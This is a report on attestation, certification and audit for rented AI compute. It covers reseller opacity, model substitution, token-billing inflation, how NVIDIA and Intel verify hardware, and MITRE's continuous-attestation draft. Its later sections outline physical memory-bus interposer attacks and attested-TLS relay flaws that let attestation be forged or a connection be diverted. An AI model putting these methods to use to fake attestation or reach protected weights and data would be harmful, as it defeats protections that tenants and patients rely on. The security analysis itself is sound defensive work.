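# Attestation, certification and audit services for outsourced AI compute

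## What a buyer of rented AI computing cannot check alone

Outsourced AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a company rents instead of owning. The work runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Some of it is training, which builds a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The rest is inference, which uses a finished model to answer requests. In both cases the customer sends work to a remote data center and gets back results and an invoice, but sees very little of how the work was done.

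Various services vouch for what a buyer cannot check. Chip makers build keys into their chips that can sign statements about what a machine is running. Accountants and certifiers examine companies and their controls, research firms test and rank them, and insurers take on some of the loss if things go wrong. How much these services are worth depends on what a buyer could have found out without them, which depends on where the buyer is in a fairly long chain of suppliers.

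### From the building to the end customer

A site owner leases out space in a building with a power connection and cooling equipment. A GPU cloud leases that space, fills it with servers and rents them out by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour), either on demand or on contracts of up to about three years. Some GPU clouds are general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, whose main business is renting out GPUs. Some of the newer neoclouds are former cryptocurrency miners. The customer who runs work on the servers is called the tenant.

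Tenants do not always know when they are renting from a reseller, which buys GPU time from a larger company and sells it under another name. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) looked up the internet addresses of the machines they tested for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In numerous tests of smaller providers, the address belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon.

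The inference seller is next in the chain. It buys GPU-hours, loads a model onto the chips and sells the model's output by the token (a word or a piece of a word). The end customer, perhaps a hospital or a software firm, buys only the output, usually through an application programming interface (API), an address to which the customer's own software sends requests. GPU clouds and inference sellers both count as compute providers here, because they run the machines or the models on them, and their customers have to trust what they say about what they run.

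A company can be both a buyer and a supplier. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its own models and rents computing on a very large scale. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) put its commitments for the year at about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda. Such a firm wants assurance from its suppliers about its weights, while its own customers want assurance from it about their data.

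Estimates of the market's size depend on what analysts include. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion for 2025. Fourth-quarter revenue was $9 billion, over three times the figure a year earlier. These figures leave out most GPU rental, since the largest general cloud companies took an estimated 76% of that revenue in 2024, according to Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will reach USD130 billion by 2030* (2025). Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy's figure of $168 billion for all cloud infrastructure, AI or otherwise, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 55% in a year.

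### Six things a buyer may want vouched for

The most basic thing a buyer cannot check alone is the quantity and quality of the computing. The value of a GPU-hour to a tenant depends on the network between the chips, on storage, and on how quickly the provider finds and repairs faults. In one common design, a single faulty part can force the operator to take a rack of 72 GPUs out of service, and a fresh rack can take from nine hours to several days to bring up. A tenant finds out about such things after signing. Nanos and colleagues had about five days with each cluster and acknowledged that this was too short to measure reliability over time. They also found that some providers charge for GPU-hours while the servers are down.

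A buyer of inference may not know which model did the work. The provider could serve a cheaper or altered model in place of the one the customer paid for, which is called model substitution. Customers see only the text they send and receive, not the model or how it runs, and *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing such services, calls this a "trust asymmetry". Comparing answers is of limited help because most models generate text partly at random, so even an honest provider will give different answers to the same question. A slightly compressed copy of a model may also do nearly as well as the original on most requests.

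A per-token bill is also hard to check. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about a conference's location with "Tangier, Morocco", produced as four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". The same text could have been split into more tokens and would look identical on the screen, so the user cannot tell if the provider reports six tokens instead of four. Reasoning models make checking harder still, because some providers charge for intermediate steps that they hide. *Token Inflation* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the provider's control of the model, the software that divides text into tokens, and the computation itself, which leaves an auditor with only indirect evidence of what the customer used.

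Whoever controls an ordinary computer can read its memory, where the tenant may have put patient records or the weights of a model that was expensive to train. Copying leaves the original intact, so a theft may leave no sign that the tenant could find. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner and operator. But the tenant still has to know that the TEE is genuine and switched on. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the usual solution, in which the model's owner releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the machine has passed a remote check.

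Location matters to a tenant who has promised customers or a regulator that data will stay in one country. The tenant can look up an internet address and the company that holds it. This can expose some resellers, but it does not establish where the chips are, because the machine at that address may pass the work on to another building.

Last, a buyer who signs for three years wants the provider to stay in business that long. Gibson's article reports that the research firm GlobalData found neoclouds spend far more cash than they generate, and that its analyst Martina Raveni warned that providers may never deliver the computing they have already sold if lenders pull back. Published accounts are only partly helpful. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) reports that Nebius earned $465.8 million in adjusted EBITDA that quarter, but this measure leaves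 out interest and the declining value of equipment, two of the largest costs for a company that borrows money to buy chips. A provider that isn't listed on a stock market need not publish even that much.

### What the different kinds of vouching are called

People in this business use the terms loosely, so this report defines them below. Several of the definitions follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies.

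- Hardware attestation: a statement, signed by a key built into a chip, about which hardware and software are running. A service known as the verifier judges the machine's evidence, and a relying party (a tenant, lender, insurer or regulator, for instance) acts on the verdict.
- Audit: gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far it meets requirements that someone set beforehand.
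- Examination: an accountant's or auditor's check of a company's controls, which ends in a formal opinion. By the US government's auditing rules, in GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, it gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.
- Certification: a third party's formal statement that a provider, facility or product meets a written standard. A third party is independent of the provider and is not a user of the thing in question.
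- Accreditation: formal recognition that a certifier or assessor is competent and impartial enough to do the work.
- Rating: a grade on a scale. The ClusterMAX grades are relative, so a GPU cloud can slip down the table merely because its competitors have improved.
- Insurance: a promise to pay if a specified loss occurs. The insurer need not make any public statement about the provider's quality, but loses money after misjudging it.

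"Attestation" has two meanings. To a computer engineer, it means that a machine produces signed evidence about its own state, which another computer checks to determine whether the machine can be trusted. To an accountant or a standards body, it means a statement that people issue after an inquiry, saying that a company or product has met the requirements. Neither can substitute for the other, but a GPU cloud provider that advertises "attested infrastructure" could mean either that a particular chip signed a measurement of its software this morning or that an accountant looked at the company's procedures last year.

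Many compute providers show customers a SOC 2 report on their data controls, which sellers often call "SOC 2 certification". In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, explains that SOC 2 is an "examination-level attestation engagement", not a certification. Her reason is that the report may cover anything from one to five subjects, including security, privacy and availability, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different things checked. ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, does lead to a certificate, but ISO/IEC says in a note to its definitions that this does not give the buyer a guarantee in the legal sense.

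### How hidden quality can shrink a market

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. He used second-hand cars as his example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car), but the argument also applies to GPU-hours, which we can illustrate with some invented prices.

Suppose rented computing hours come in two grades. A good hour, on a healthy chip with a fast network, is worth $3.00 to a tenant and costs the seller $2.40 to supply. A poor hour is worth $1.50 and costs $1.00. Half of the hours on offer are good, but tenants cannot tell which half. A tenant who knows the proportions will pay no more than the average value, $2.25. That more than covers the cost of a poor hour but is 15 cents less than a good hour costs, so the sellers of good hours leave. Tenants then realise that only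 poor hours remain, and the price falls to $1.50 or below. This can happen even if no seller lies, and each good hour that goes unsold wastes 60 cents of value that tenant and seller could have shared.

If at least 60% of the hours were good, the average value would reach $2.40 and the better sellers could stay, although they would in effect be subsidising the worse ones. In Akerlof's own model, where quality varies continuously, no cars are sold. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, and quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum. At any price up to that maximum, only owners whose cars are worth less than the price will sell, so the average car on offer is worth half the price to its owner and three quarters of the price to a buyer. At higher prices every owner will sell, but the average car is still worth less to a buyer than the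 price. Buyers therefore refuse every price, even though each car would be worth more to them than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money buyers lose.

GPU rental is growing too fast to be in that condition. Tenants can evidently see some differences in quality, since Nanos and colleagues found that CoreWeave, their top-rated provider, could consistently charge more than its rivals. The lemons argument seems to apply more to whatever the customer never discovers, such as a compressed model, a padded token count or a copied file. A seller who cheats in these ways can undercut an honest competitor indefinitely, because customers have no evidence that would justify paying the honest one more.

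A credible certificate would change this by letting better sellers prove their quality. In the example, a tenant would pay up to $3.00 for a certified hour, so a good seller could spend up to 60 cents an hour on certification. Sellers of poor hours would want the same certificate, so the scheme works only if the certifier turns most of them away. If certification costs 10 cents an hour, good sellers need $2.50. Once more than a third of certified hours are poor, tenants who know this will pay less than $2.50, and good sellers will leave the market again. The buyer is therefore paying for the certifier's strictness, which can't be taken for granted when the seller pays the certifier's fee. Akerlof also noted that institutions that deal with uncertain quality tend to be large and few, and can acquire a harmful degree of power.

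Buyers have other protections, which are good enough for some purposes. Akerlof saw a brand name as a way for disappointed customers to retaliate, because they can stop buying, and a GPU cloud that hopes to renew large contracts has reason to avoid disappointing its customers. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller. CoreWeave and Oracle have begun to promise that a rack will be available 99% of the time, with penalties if it is not, and a tenant can check that promise by monitoring the machines. Tenants can also run their own tests, and many of the simple ones that Nanos and colleagues use take less than a minute. However, some providers scored very well on a standard network speed test but performed poorly on real downloads, apparently because they manage traffic with the test in mind.

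A customer cannot retaliate over a substitution it never detected, or claim a penalty for stolen weights without evidence of the theft. Even with evidence, a penalty clause is worth little against a provider that has run out of money. Outside audits do not necessarily solve the problem of detection. *Token Inflation* examines three methods for auditing token bills and finds that all of them discourage overcharging but none can guarantee an accurate bill, because each relies on evidence that the provider controls. The stronger remedies it names would tie the token count to independent evidence of the computation, through hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof, or a trusted outsider who runs the work again.

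## How hardware attestation works and who operates the verifier

In hardware attestation, the chip signs a description of the machine with a key that the provider cannot read, even though it owns the chip. The provider therefore cannot sign a false description unless it breaks the hardware, which the next section covers.

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to run it on a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. It has uploaded the encrypted weights and kept the decryption key. It wants to send the key only to a server whose owner can't read the decrypted weights.

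### The five roles

RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides remote attestation among several roles, five of which matter here.

- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. In the example this is the server, whose processor and GPU each produce their own.
- The endorser vouches for the key that signs the evidence. This is normally the chip's manufacturer, so Intel for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU.
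- The reference value provider publishes the measurements that an unaltered machine should produce. NVIDIA does this for its own firmware and drivers, and whoever built the tenant's software does it for the rest.
- The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values, applies a policy and issues a verdict.
- The relying party in the example is the company that owns the model.

RFC 9334 lets one organisation fill several roles, which matters a good deal for GPUs.

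### One request from start to finish

The tenant's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operating system cannot read it. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). NVIDIA's GPUs also have a confidential mode, but it works only alongside a processor with this kind of protection, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025).

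The exchange starts with a nonce, a random number used only once. The tenant or the verifier picks it, and the chips must include it in the evidence they sign. Otherwise the provider could save valid evidence on Monday, alter the machine on Tuesday and keep presenting Monday's evidence.

By this time the machine has measured most of its software. A measurement is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. As the virtual machine starts, the system records hashes of its firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and the operating system's core, or kernel. The GPU has its own start-up sequence. According to Gu and colleagues, a small security processor starts first and launches the GPU's control software only after checking NVIDIA's signature on it.

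Each chip then signs its evidence. On the Intel chip, a protected program called the quoting enclave signs the measurements and the nonce, and the signed result is called a quote. The NVIDIA GPU's signature traces back to an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. This key is unique to each GPU and cannot be changed. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI on both kinds of chip, the GPU puts the nonce into a report, signs the report with a second key called the attestation key, and supplies certificates that link this key to NVIDIA.

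The verifier traces the certificates back to the manufacturer, checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them, and checks the nonce. It then compares the measurements with the reference values. The GPU has two sets of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware that the GPU runs when it starts.

The verdict is usually a signed token, a short file that any relying party can check. A guide by Intel (2026) includes a sample token for a machine with NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips. For each GPU, the token lists the model, driver version and VBIOS version. It also shows that the GPU started securely, that debugging access was off and that the measurements matched. A single true-or-false field gives the overall result for all the GPUs.

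Whether a machine passes attestation depends on the policy applied to its evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for private inference on TDX and an H100, an older NVIDIA chip. Its client accepts a processor with the status "OutOfDate", meaning it lacks some of Intel's security updates. A stricter tenant could correctly verify the same evidence and still refuse the machine.

RFC 9334 describes two ways for the verdict to reach the relying party. In the "background check" arrangement, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, who passes it to a verifier. In the "passport" arrangement, the machine obtains a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. *OpenPcc* uses the passport arrangement. The verifier supplies the nonce, and the client relies on the token's expiry time, which is five minutes after issue. The verdict may therefore be up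 to five minutes old when the client sends its data.

Reusing tokens limits the delay that attestation adds. In *OpenPcc*'s tests, collecting the evidence and getting a verdict from the outside verifiers took about two seconds, while the client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds. Across a range of request sizes, the wait for the first word of an answer rose by a median of 6.7% compared with the same service without protection. Those tests used a small model on one GPU, with all the machines on a single host, so the figures could differ for a large service.

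### Tying the evidence together

A dishonest provider could combine a processor quote from one server with a GPU report from another, so two valid reports do not prove that both chips are in the same machine. One precaution is to make both chips answer the same challenge. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) requires the GPU's nonce to be derived by a fixed rule from the same inputs as the processor's nonce. The verifier can then calculate the expected GPU nonce and compare it with the one in the report.

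Even with a shared nonce, the provider could pass the number to a GPU in another building. The encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU removes much of this risk. When the machine starts, the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine establishes a shared secret with the GPU, and both sides derive keys from it to protect the data that passes between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the GPU releases these keys only after the whole chain of evidence passes verification. Because the processor protects the software that set up the channel, the tenant's trust in the GPU begins with the processor. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software on clusters of servers, therefore treats the processor as the anchor of trust and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

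Large models need several GPUs, and how well the connections between them are protected depends on the chip generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its main memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, even in confidential mode. Blackwell chips encrypt both. However, on the B300, a Blackwell model, several tenants can share the switches that join the GPUs, and the provider's software manages those switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a tenant could verify the processor and the GPU's mode but could not yet obtain signed evidence about the switch-management software or the routes it had set up.

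The tenant also needs to know that its connection ends inside the machine that produced the evidence. In *OpenPcc*, the confidential virtual machine creates a key pair at start-up, keeps the private key and submits the public key with its evidence. The verifier hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result in the signed token. The client computes the same hash and stops if the two differ. If they match, it can encrypt its data so that only that machine can read it.

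Ordinary network equipment can break this link. Many services use a load balancer that decrypts incoming traffic to decide which server to send it to, so the client's connection ends at the load balancer. Spina and colleagues suggest either a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it or a second encrypted channel inside the first. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can also divert connections made with attested TLS, one method of creating the link.

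### Releasing the key to a machine that passes

A verifier's verdict provides protection only when someone bases a decision on it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, considers three parties who do not trust one another. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights and design secret. The data owner, who sends the requests, wants to keep the requests and answers secret. The service provider runs the machine and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see any of this information.

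In this design, the program inside the TEE fetches the encrypted weights and contacts the key management service that holds the decryption key. The program sends the service signed evidence that includes a temporary public key. If the evidence passes, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary key and sends it back. The provider's network carries these messages, but the provider cannot read them. If the evidence fails, the service withholds the decryption key and the weights stay encrypted.

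The key's security depends heavily on where the key management service runs. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own service, which may already be able to check the attestation evidence. But anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can change the rules for releasing the key and then request it, and the cloud company has physical access to the service. The model owner can instead run the service on its own machine, but must secure an internet connection and write software that checks the evidence correctly. The most protective option is to create the key inside the TEE and keep it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the research organisation RAND requires this for its two highest levels of model security. This option is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

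A service can protect the model in this way and still expose the customer. Some services decrypt each request before it reaches the TEE, so the provider sees the request even though it never sees the weights. To avoid this, the client has to either check the evidence and encrypt its request directly for the TEE, or use a key service that decrypts only for the TEE. A hospital buying "confidential inference" would need to ask whether the service protects the hospital's requests or only the model weights.

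The parties also need to know what the approved program does. A matching hash shows that the machine loaded a particular file, but that file may contain a bug or an instruction to copy every request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all the parties to be able to read the source code. They also want the build to be reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so that each party can build the program and compare hashes. If only the model owner builds it, the customer cannot rule out that the owner added code to record requests.

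According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service but not everything an outsider would need to rebuild them. Google publishes neither the source code nor the compiled programs for its equivalent. Anthropic has published neither for its design, which *OpenPcc* describes as a high-level overview with no implementation that others could deploy.

### What NVIDIA's and Intel's services do

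NVIDIA runs three services that together check a GPU. The verifier is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which receives the GPU's evidence over the internet, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed token. NRAS runs in a TEE. NVIDIA discloses that it collects the sender's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so it can learn something about where customers use confidential GPUs.

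The reference values come from the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, a library of signed files that list the expected measurements. Anyone can query the service. An IETF page on it shows entries for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches.

The third service reports whether a certificate has been revoked, using the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If someone extracts a GPU's key, NVIDIA can revoke the GPU's certificate, and verifiers that check its status will then reject the chip. In Intel's sample token, the certificates behind the GPU's report expire on December 31, 9999, so relying parties depend on NVIDIA to revoke any that should no longer be trusted.

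Intel Trust Authority is Intel's verifier, and gives a single result for the whole machine. It checks the TDX quote itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. It then checks the signature on the token NVIDIA returns and includes that token in its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NRAS is down or too slow, Intel issues no token, and a relying party that requires one will not release its key. An NVIDIA outage could therefore stop a tenant from starting new machines in a data center that is working normally.

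Intel can also check GPU evidence with a local copy of NVIDIA's verification software, so it doesn't have to call NRAS for each verdict. The local software still needs reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

### MITRE's draft framework

Most hardware attestation happens when a machine starts. A program that passes may later load unauthorised code or be compromised by an attacker, but the original verdict will not change. Spina and colleagues wrote their framework mainly to address this problem. It is a public draft, dated May 2026, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, in collaboration with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. MITRE accepted comments until August 31. Rogers (2026), in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era*, still described the draft as open for review on September 2, and no final version appears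 to have followed by early December.

The framework sorts evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers whether the TEE is genuine and its firmware is acceptable, which is what most services check today. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and if any one fails, the whole server fails.

The image layer covers the software loaded into the TEE, including the settings of any safety filters around a model. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes and take too long to hash at every start, so the framework uses encryption that reveals any alteration when the machine decrypts the file. The framework also guards against a dishonest employee of the tenant, because the platform's vendor sets the reference values for the operating system's kernel and the tenant's administrators cannot override them.

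The runtime layer repeats the checks while the program runs, every 60 seconds by default. It looks for changes to the kernel, unexpected programs and unexpected network connections. If a machine stops reporting for two intervals, the system treats this as a failure. The relying party can then withdraw the machine's access to keys, but this cannot recover weights that an attacker has already copied.

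Checks of this kind can involve gigabytes of memory, some of it private, so the framework puts the appraiser, the component that evaluates the evidence, inside or next to the protected environment and sends out only its signed result. This saves bandwidth, keeps the tenant's data private and makes it harder for the provider to interfere with the evaluation.

The appraiser runs on the same machine it checks. A chip's signature covers the platform layer, but the runtime layer is software checking other software in the same TEE. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a badly configured or altered appraiser could sign false passes, and recommend including a hash of its settings in the evidence. They also say that an attacker who stays within a program's normal pattern of behaviour will not trigger the runtime checks. The runtime layer is probably a good way to detect attacks, but weaker proof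 than the chip's signature. Invary, whose chief executive is Rogers, sells runtime checking and so has a commercial interest in this layer.

The framework also sorts trust anchors into three types, according to whom the relying party has to trust. With Type A, the relying party can check the hardware's evidence against the manufacturer's public certificates without relying on any company's online service. With Type B, the cloud company runs a service that checks the evidence and certifies the result. With Type C, the chip vendor runs that service. One machine can combine types, for example Type A for the processor and Type C for the GPU. Spina and colleagues do not rank the three, but they want providers to disclose which one applies to each piece of evidence.

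### How independent a third-party verifier can be

An annex to the framework, MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), describes which of these routes are available in practice. For processors, a tenant may be able to use direct evidence or a cloud company's service, depending on the platform. For GPUs, the only available route is the chip vendor's service. The annex describes the direct route as "not currently available on managed offerings", in which the cloud company sets up the confidential machine for the customer. A tenant who rents a confidential NVIDIA GPU in the usual way therefore relies on NVIDIA to verify its own chip.

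This is a particular problem for end customers. Under the framework, they are expected to accept only direct evidence by default, because they did not choose the cloud company. For anyone who accepts only direct evidence, the annex counts the vendor's GPU verdict as "not applicable", which under the framework's rules does not lower the overall result. Unless the operator makes GPU evidence compulsory, a hospital that keeps to the default could receive a pass based only on evidence about the processor.

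A verifier such as Intel Trust Authority is valuable because it is a third party to the cloud company. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's service because Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and operates the authority that certifies them. A neocloud's tenant who uses Intel's and NVIDIA's services gets assessments from companies other than the neocloud. For the GPU itself, however, the verifier relays NVIDIA's assessment rather than making its own. Standards bodies call a maker's assessment of its own product a first-party assessment, and it remains one when another company forwards the result.

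A customer who runs the verifier locally doesn't need NVIDIA to issue each verdict, but NVIDIA still controls the reference values and revocations. NVIDIA also steers customers towards its own service, NRAS, in documentation such as *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Tenants can run a program called Trustee in their own trusted environment to release secrets to approved machines, but NVIDIA's instructions set it up to send GPU evidence to NRAS. In its terms for the research version of the service, NVIDIA forbids production use and does not allow anyone to develop a competing product from the service's output without written permission.

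A tenant has to trust NVIDIA whoever runs the verifier, because NVIDIA designed the chip, installed the key and signs the firmware. An outside verifier working from NVIDIA's signatures could not detect a back door that NVIDIA had built in. An independent verifier would be more useful against ordinary failings, such as an outage, a wrong reference value or a slow revocation. For example, revoking a GPU's certificate makes an expensive chip useless for confidential work, and NVIDIA might hesitate to do that to a large customer. A verifier with its own list of unacceptable chips and firmware could refuse them sooner.

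Such a verifier would need to understand the hardware, but NVIDIA publishes little about it. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the GPU. They could not establish which of two internal processors produces the GPU's evidence, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents conflict. They judged that this didn't affect security, since both processors are inside the protected area, but it shows how much outsiders have to trust NVIDIA about details they can't check. A common format may eventually make it easier to change verifiers. The Linux Foundation has taken on TRACE, an open specification for evidence about running AI workloads, which is backed by AMD, Intel and Microsoft, among others. But a new verifier would still have to get its GPU reference values from NVIDIA.

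### What a valid hardware attestation proves

The table assumes that every check passed, that the evidence was fresh and that nobody had broken the hardware.

| Subject | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | A key that the manufacturer certified, and has not revoked, signed the evidence | Which building or country the chip is in |
| Protection | Confidential mode was on and debugging was off | That every link between GPUs is safe: the H100 does not encrypt NVLink, and B300 tenants cannot check the switch routes |
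| Software | The measured firmware, drivers and programs match the reference values | That the software has no flaws and does not copy data; someone has to read the source code |
| Time | The machine was in this state when it took the measurements, often at start-up | What has happened since, unless the checks continue |
| Connection | If the evidence includes the machine's public key, only that machine can read data encrypted with it | Who is at the other end, if the evidence has no such key or a load balancer decrypts the traffic |
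| Model | The approved program loaded the expected weights, if the evidence covers both | Which model answered a given request, if the evidence covers only the platform |
| Billing | The software that counts tokens is the approved version, if it runs inside the TEE and the evidence covers it | That the count is right, or that the invoice matches it |
| Capacity | How many GPUs produced valid reports | Their speed, the quality of the network and whether the machine will stay available |
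| The provider | Nothing | Its staff, its procedures and its finances |

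## Where hardware attestation fails

Everything in that table assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine, that the customer's connection ends at the machine that passed attestation, that the machine has not changed since then, and that the chip maker's firmware and keys are sound. Each of these assumptions can be false. Software can fix some of the failures, but not tampering, at least on current chips.

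### Physical access

A server's processor exchanges data with its memory modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, encrypt the data a confidential virtual machine sends over those wires. Beyond that, the chip makers rely on the data center to keep attackers away from the server. Companies that use the chips have often argued that an attack on the bus would need a laboratory and expensive equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that earlier research put the cost at around $170,000.

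In 2025 two groups of university researchers attacked TEEs with cheap equipment. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, attacked SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs. It obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. Battering RAM worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP with a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind it. Both attacks work only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

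That October, the WireTap group extended its work to DDR5, the memory current servers use, with an attack called TEE.fail. It also cost under $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts. The attack exploits Intel's move to a simpler form of encryption, which can protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes but leaks some information about repeated data. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's checks can give. With one of these keys, they could use an unprotected computer to sign a report describing any software they liked. They also extracted keys from software running in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips, which have a feature meant to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

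NVIDIA's confidential computing failed along with Intel's. A tenant's trust in the GPU depends on trust in the processor, so once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could pass off another computer's genuine GPU report as their own. They ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. A dishonest provider could therefore take a key from one server and use it to vouch for unprotected ones.

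A successor attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026 and uses $159 of parts, not counting research and assembly. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs one brief visit to install the device. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, which could only observe memory traffic, this one changes what the processor gets back from memory. This works because these chips check that data is encrypted but not that it is current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider it the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX machine rather than only read its data. In TDX's default mode, they could read a victim's memory. Even in the stronger "cryptographic integrity" mode, they could give their own backdoored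 virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one.

The chip makers responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM because it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It recommended the cryptographic integrity mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop later forged a measurement in that mode. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position. AMD plans no mitigations either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the encryption on current processors, so the weakness is likely to last as long as the servers do.

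This position is consistent for a chip maker, but it leaves a gap for a tenant, because the owner of a rented server is the party best placed to open the machine. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), which accompanies the draft framework described earlier, has the same gap. It lists a malicious insider at the cloud company as an adversary, but excludes probing and other physical attacks because the company's physical security is supposed to deal with them. It therefore excludes physical attacks by a malicious technician with a rack key, even though that technician is one of the insiders it lists.

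How much this matters depends on the building's security. The Ritual essay points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and that installing a device there would involve several people who might leave traces or talk. I expect less protection at a small neocloud in leased space, where the landlord's staff and repair contractors may also have access to the racks.

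*DDRop* also mentions devices planted during shipping and governments that compel access. Blockchain networks that admitted anonymous operators based on a valid report were the most exposed. According to the essay, every such network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

### The connection

A customer who checks a machine's hardware attestation evidence assumes that their data then goes to that machine. Attested TLS is meant to ensure this. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys, and many versions of attested TLS deliver the evidence during that handshake.

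*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches for message sequences that would break a protocol, to test for three guarantees of increasing strength. The weakest ties the evidence to the secret that the two sides first agree on, the next to the keys that protect the handshake, and the strongest to the keys that encrypt the customer's data. Four of the seven methods provided none of these guarantees, and the other three provided only the weakest. A method the researchers designed provided the two weaker guarantees. None of the eight provided the strongest, so a client could accept evidence from a genuine machine and still send its data to a different one.

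One of the seven methods puts the server's public key in the evidence. This helps if the client encrypts its data directly with that key, but in TLS the server uses the key to sign the handshake, and the keys that encrypt the data come from a separate exchange. The researchers call the flaw a "relay" attack. Some press reports call it "diversion", but the researchers use that word for a different flaw they had found earlier, which they assumed was fixed when they began this analysis.

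The attacker needs no physical access. Sardar and colleagues list Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, among the affected systems, along with Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, software from Privasys and a sample implementation adopted by an industry group. They first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. It was assigned CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Edgeless published an advisory in July, the industry group archived its sample the same month, and Privasys changed its method in September. Meta does not appear in the researchers' timeline of acknowledgements.

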